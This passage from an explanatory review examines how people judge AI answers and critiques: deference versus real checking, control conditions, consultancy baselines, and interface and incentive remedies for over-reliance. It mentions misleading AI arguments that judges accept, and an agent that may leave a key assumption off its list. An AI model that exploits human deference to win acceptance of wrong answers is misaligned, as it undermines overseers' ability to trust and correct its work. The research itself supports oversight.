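The AI alone scored 37.7%, slightly below people who had its help. About two-thirds of those people's gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly. The change on questions it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching the AI's errors.

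That is the most likely interpretation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two gains is 12 points, with a standard error of about 7, so it could be due to chance. The gain where the AI was wrong could be anywhere from −2 to 13 points. Some of that gain may also have come from deference, since the AI's second suggestion could be right when its first was wrong.

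Taking a majority vote of three unaided people achieved most of the improvement that this kind of help did, scoring 35.2% compared with 38.3%. A vote of three people with help scored 38.5%, only 3.3 points higher than the unaided vote. Even the "unaided" participants could search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

Xu and colleagues used questions about long stories, obscure facts, science, logic and whether an AI was behaving deceptively. None of their question sets consists of mathematical problems, and they left out questions with complicated formatting, which probably excluded a good deal of mathematics. They mention only isolated mathematical examples, such as knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit) and deeply nested true-or-false expressions. They list the nested expressions among the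 questions where people relied too much on the AI, but they give no separate accuracy figures for mathematics.

### Control conditions

An experiment on mathematical solutions needs controls that separate deference from checking. One is the *bare verdict* described at the start, which shows how much of a critique's benefit comes from knowing the AI's verdict.

Judges may do better with a full critique than with the verdict alone only because the reasons make the verdict more persuasive. Consider judges who are right 55% of the time by themselves and an AI that is right 75% of the time. If the judges follow a bare verdict 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise rely on their own judgment, they score 67%. If reasons make them follow it 90% of the time, they score 73% without checking the solutions any better. A bare verdict also takes only a second to read, which leaves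 judges more time to work on the problem.

*Irrelevant text* of equal length, attached to the same verdict, shows whether judges respond to the content of the reasons or just to the presence of an explanation. For the pen solution, it might describe how carefully the AI compared each number with the problem. It is hard to write empty text that doesn't make judges suspicious. If they notice that a paragraph has nothing to do with packs or prices, they may distrust the verdict as well, which would make genuine arguments look better than they are.

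Giving people *equal time* in every condition rules out any benefit from extra thinking time, but it also counts the reading time against the argument, as discussed under scoring. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people aimed for 20 minutes of research with or without guidance, so following a poor suggestion left less time for their own ideas.

Comparing the judge's score with that of the *AI alone* shows whether the judge adds anything. This is a demanding standard. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the AI's score depends on how the experimenter questions it. In Bowman and colleagues' study, people working with the model beat the model alone by 18 points on exam questions when the model answered directly, but by only 10 when it could use chains of thought. Judges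 can also beat the AI without checking its reasons, as in the opening example.

Because *consultancy* randomly assigns which side the AI argues, judges cannot score well just by deferring to the AI. The random assignment also produces many wrong arguments to study, but it makes consultancy easy to beat. *Open consultancy* is a harder baseline because judges can score well by deferring. As of 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a frontier model.

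*Recording judgements before and after the argument* shows who changed their mind, and rules out the possibility that one group had better judges. An answer key is still needed to tell whether the changes were improvements. In *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), five people rated 100 chatbot replies, then revised their ratings after seeing a list of problems found by GPT-4. The average correlation between one person's ratings and the group's rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The ratings also moved closer to GPT-4's own, which the participants hadn't seen. GPT-4 may have pointed out real faults, or everyone may have deferred to the same list. The experiment can't distinguish the two because no reply had a known correct rating. Asking for a judgement before the argument also carries the risk, mentioned earlier, that people stick to their first answer.

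*Splitting the results by whether the AI's argument was right* is the most direct test of deference. In each group, the experimenter has to compare people who saw the argument with unaided people on the same questions, because questions that mislead an AI are usually harder for people too. In Xu and colleagues' study, people with help were 36 points less accurate where the AI was wrong than where it was right, but the gap for unaided people was 24 points.

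For mathematical solutions, it also helps to split the results by whether the solution is correct. Accuracy then changes differently depending on whether judges check the argument, defer to the AI or merely become stricter.

| Solution | Argument | Stricter judge | Deferring judge | Checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | For rejection (right) | Better | Better | Better |
| Wrong | For acceptance (misleading) | Better | Worse | No worse |
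| Correct | For acceptance (right) | Worse | Better | Better |
| Correct | For rejection (misleading) | Worse | Worse | No worse |

The 75-cent argument for the pen solution belongs in the second row. If an experiment had 800 judgements, split equally between correct and wrong solutions, and the adviser were right 90% of the time, the second and fourth rows would contain only about 40 judgements each. Assigning the arguments at random would put 200 in each row.

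### Reducing over-reliance

The simplest remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people and AI worked together less effectively when the AI presented its answer and reasons first. One of Bowman and colleagues' participants reported that asking for facts before asking for an answer helped them avoid being primed with false answers. Answering first may help, but it doesn't prevent deference when people know little about the subject. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, and many still trusted its wrong answers.

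Paying for accuracy didn't clearly help either. People without guidance were right 74% of the time in both waves of that experiment, although only people in the second wave earned $15 per right answer. The £6 bonus for good questioning in the smaller experiment had no detectable effect. One reason may be that checking often earns people too little to justify the time. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time and 20 minutes of research would reveal one error in five, the research raises the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents at $15 per right answer.

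The same calculation suggests making checks easier. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which explanations or interfaces reduced over-reliance in controlled settings, including *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023). In their own reading of individual questions, suggestions helped when they told people what to look for in a long text, because confirming a specific claim is easier than searching for an answer. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%, though the sample had only 16 such questions. On tedious questions that a careful person could answer alone, people tended to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

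By this account, if an argument takes longer to check than the solution itself, people are likely to accept or ignore it without checking.

Xu and colleagues also tried withholding the AI's overall answer. GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones and answered them, people supplied answers where it was unsure, and then the model combined the answers into a final one. This avoided the lopsided pattern seen with the two suggested answers, but it didn't raise accuracy. The final answers were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided people. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each statement into formal logic but skipped the step of finding a solution that satisfied them all.

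Another approach is to consult people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. On 952 questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone. Using people's answers where the model seemed unsure raised this to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a larger gain was possible, but the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions those were. The study was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points.

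Better displays can save time without making people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that searches the web and answers questions. The tasks weren't mathematical problems, though one in a preliminary study involved calculating a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts at that task were wrong. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

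Twelve people tested the new display. They found errors faster than with the old display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than they had been with the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. All three figures are rough because so few people took part.

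In an earlier comparison of three designs, also with twelve people, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of requirements. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A list of assumptions for the pen solution would be useful if it included "Maya can buy part of a pack". But a model that had overlooked the rounding might also leave that assumption off the list.
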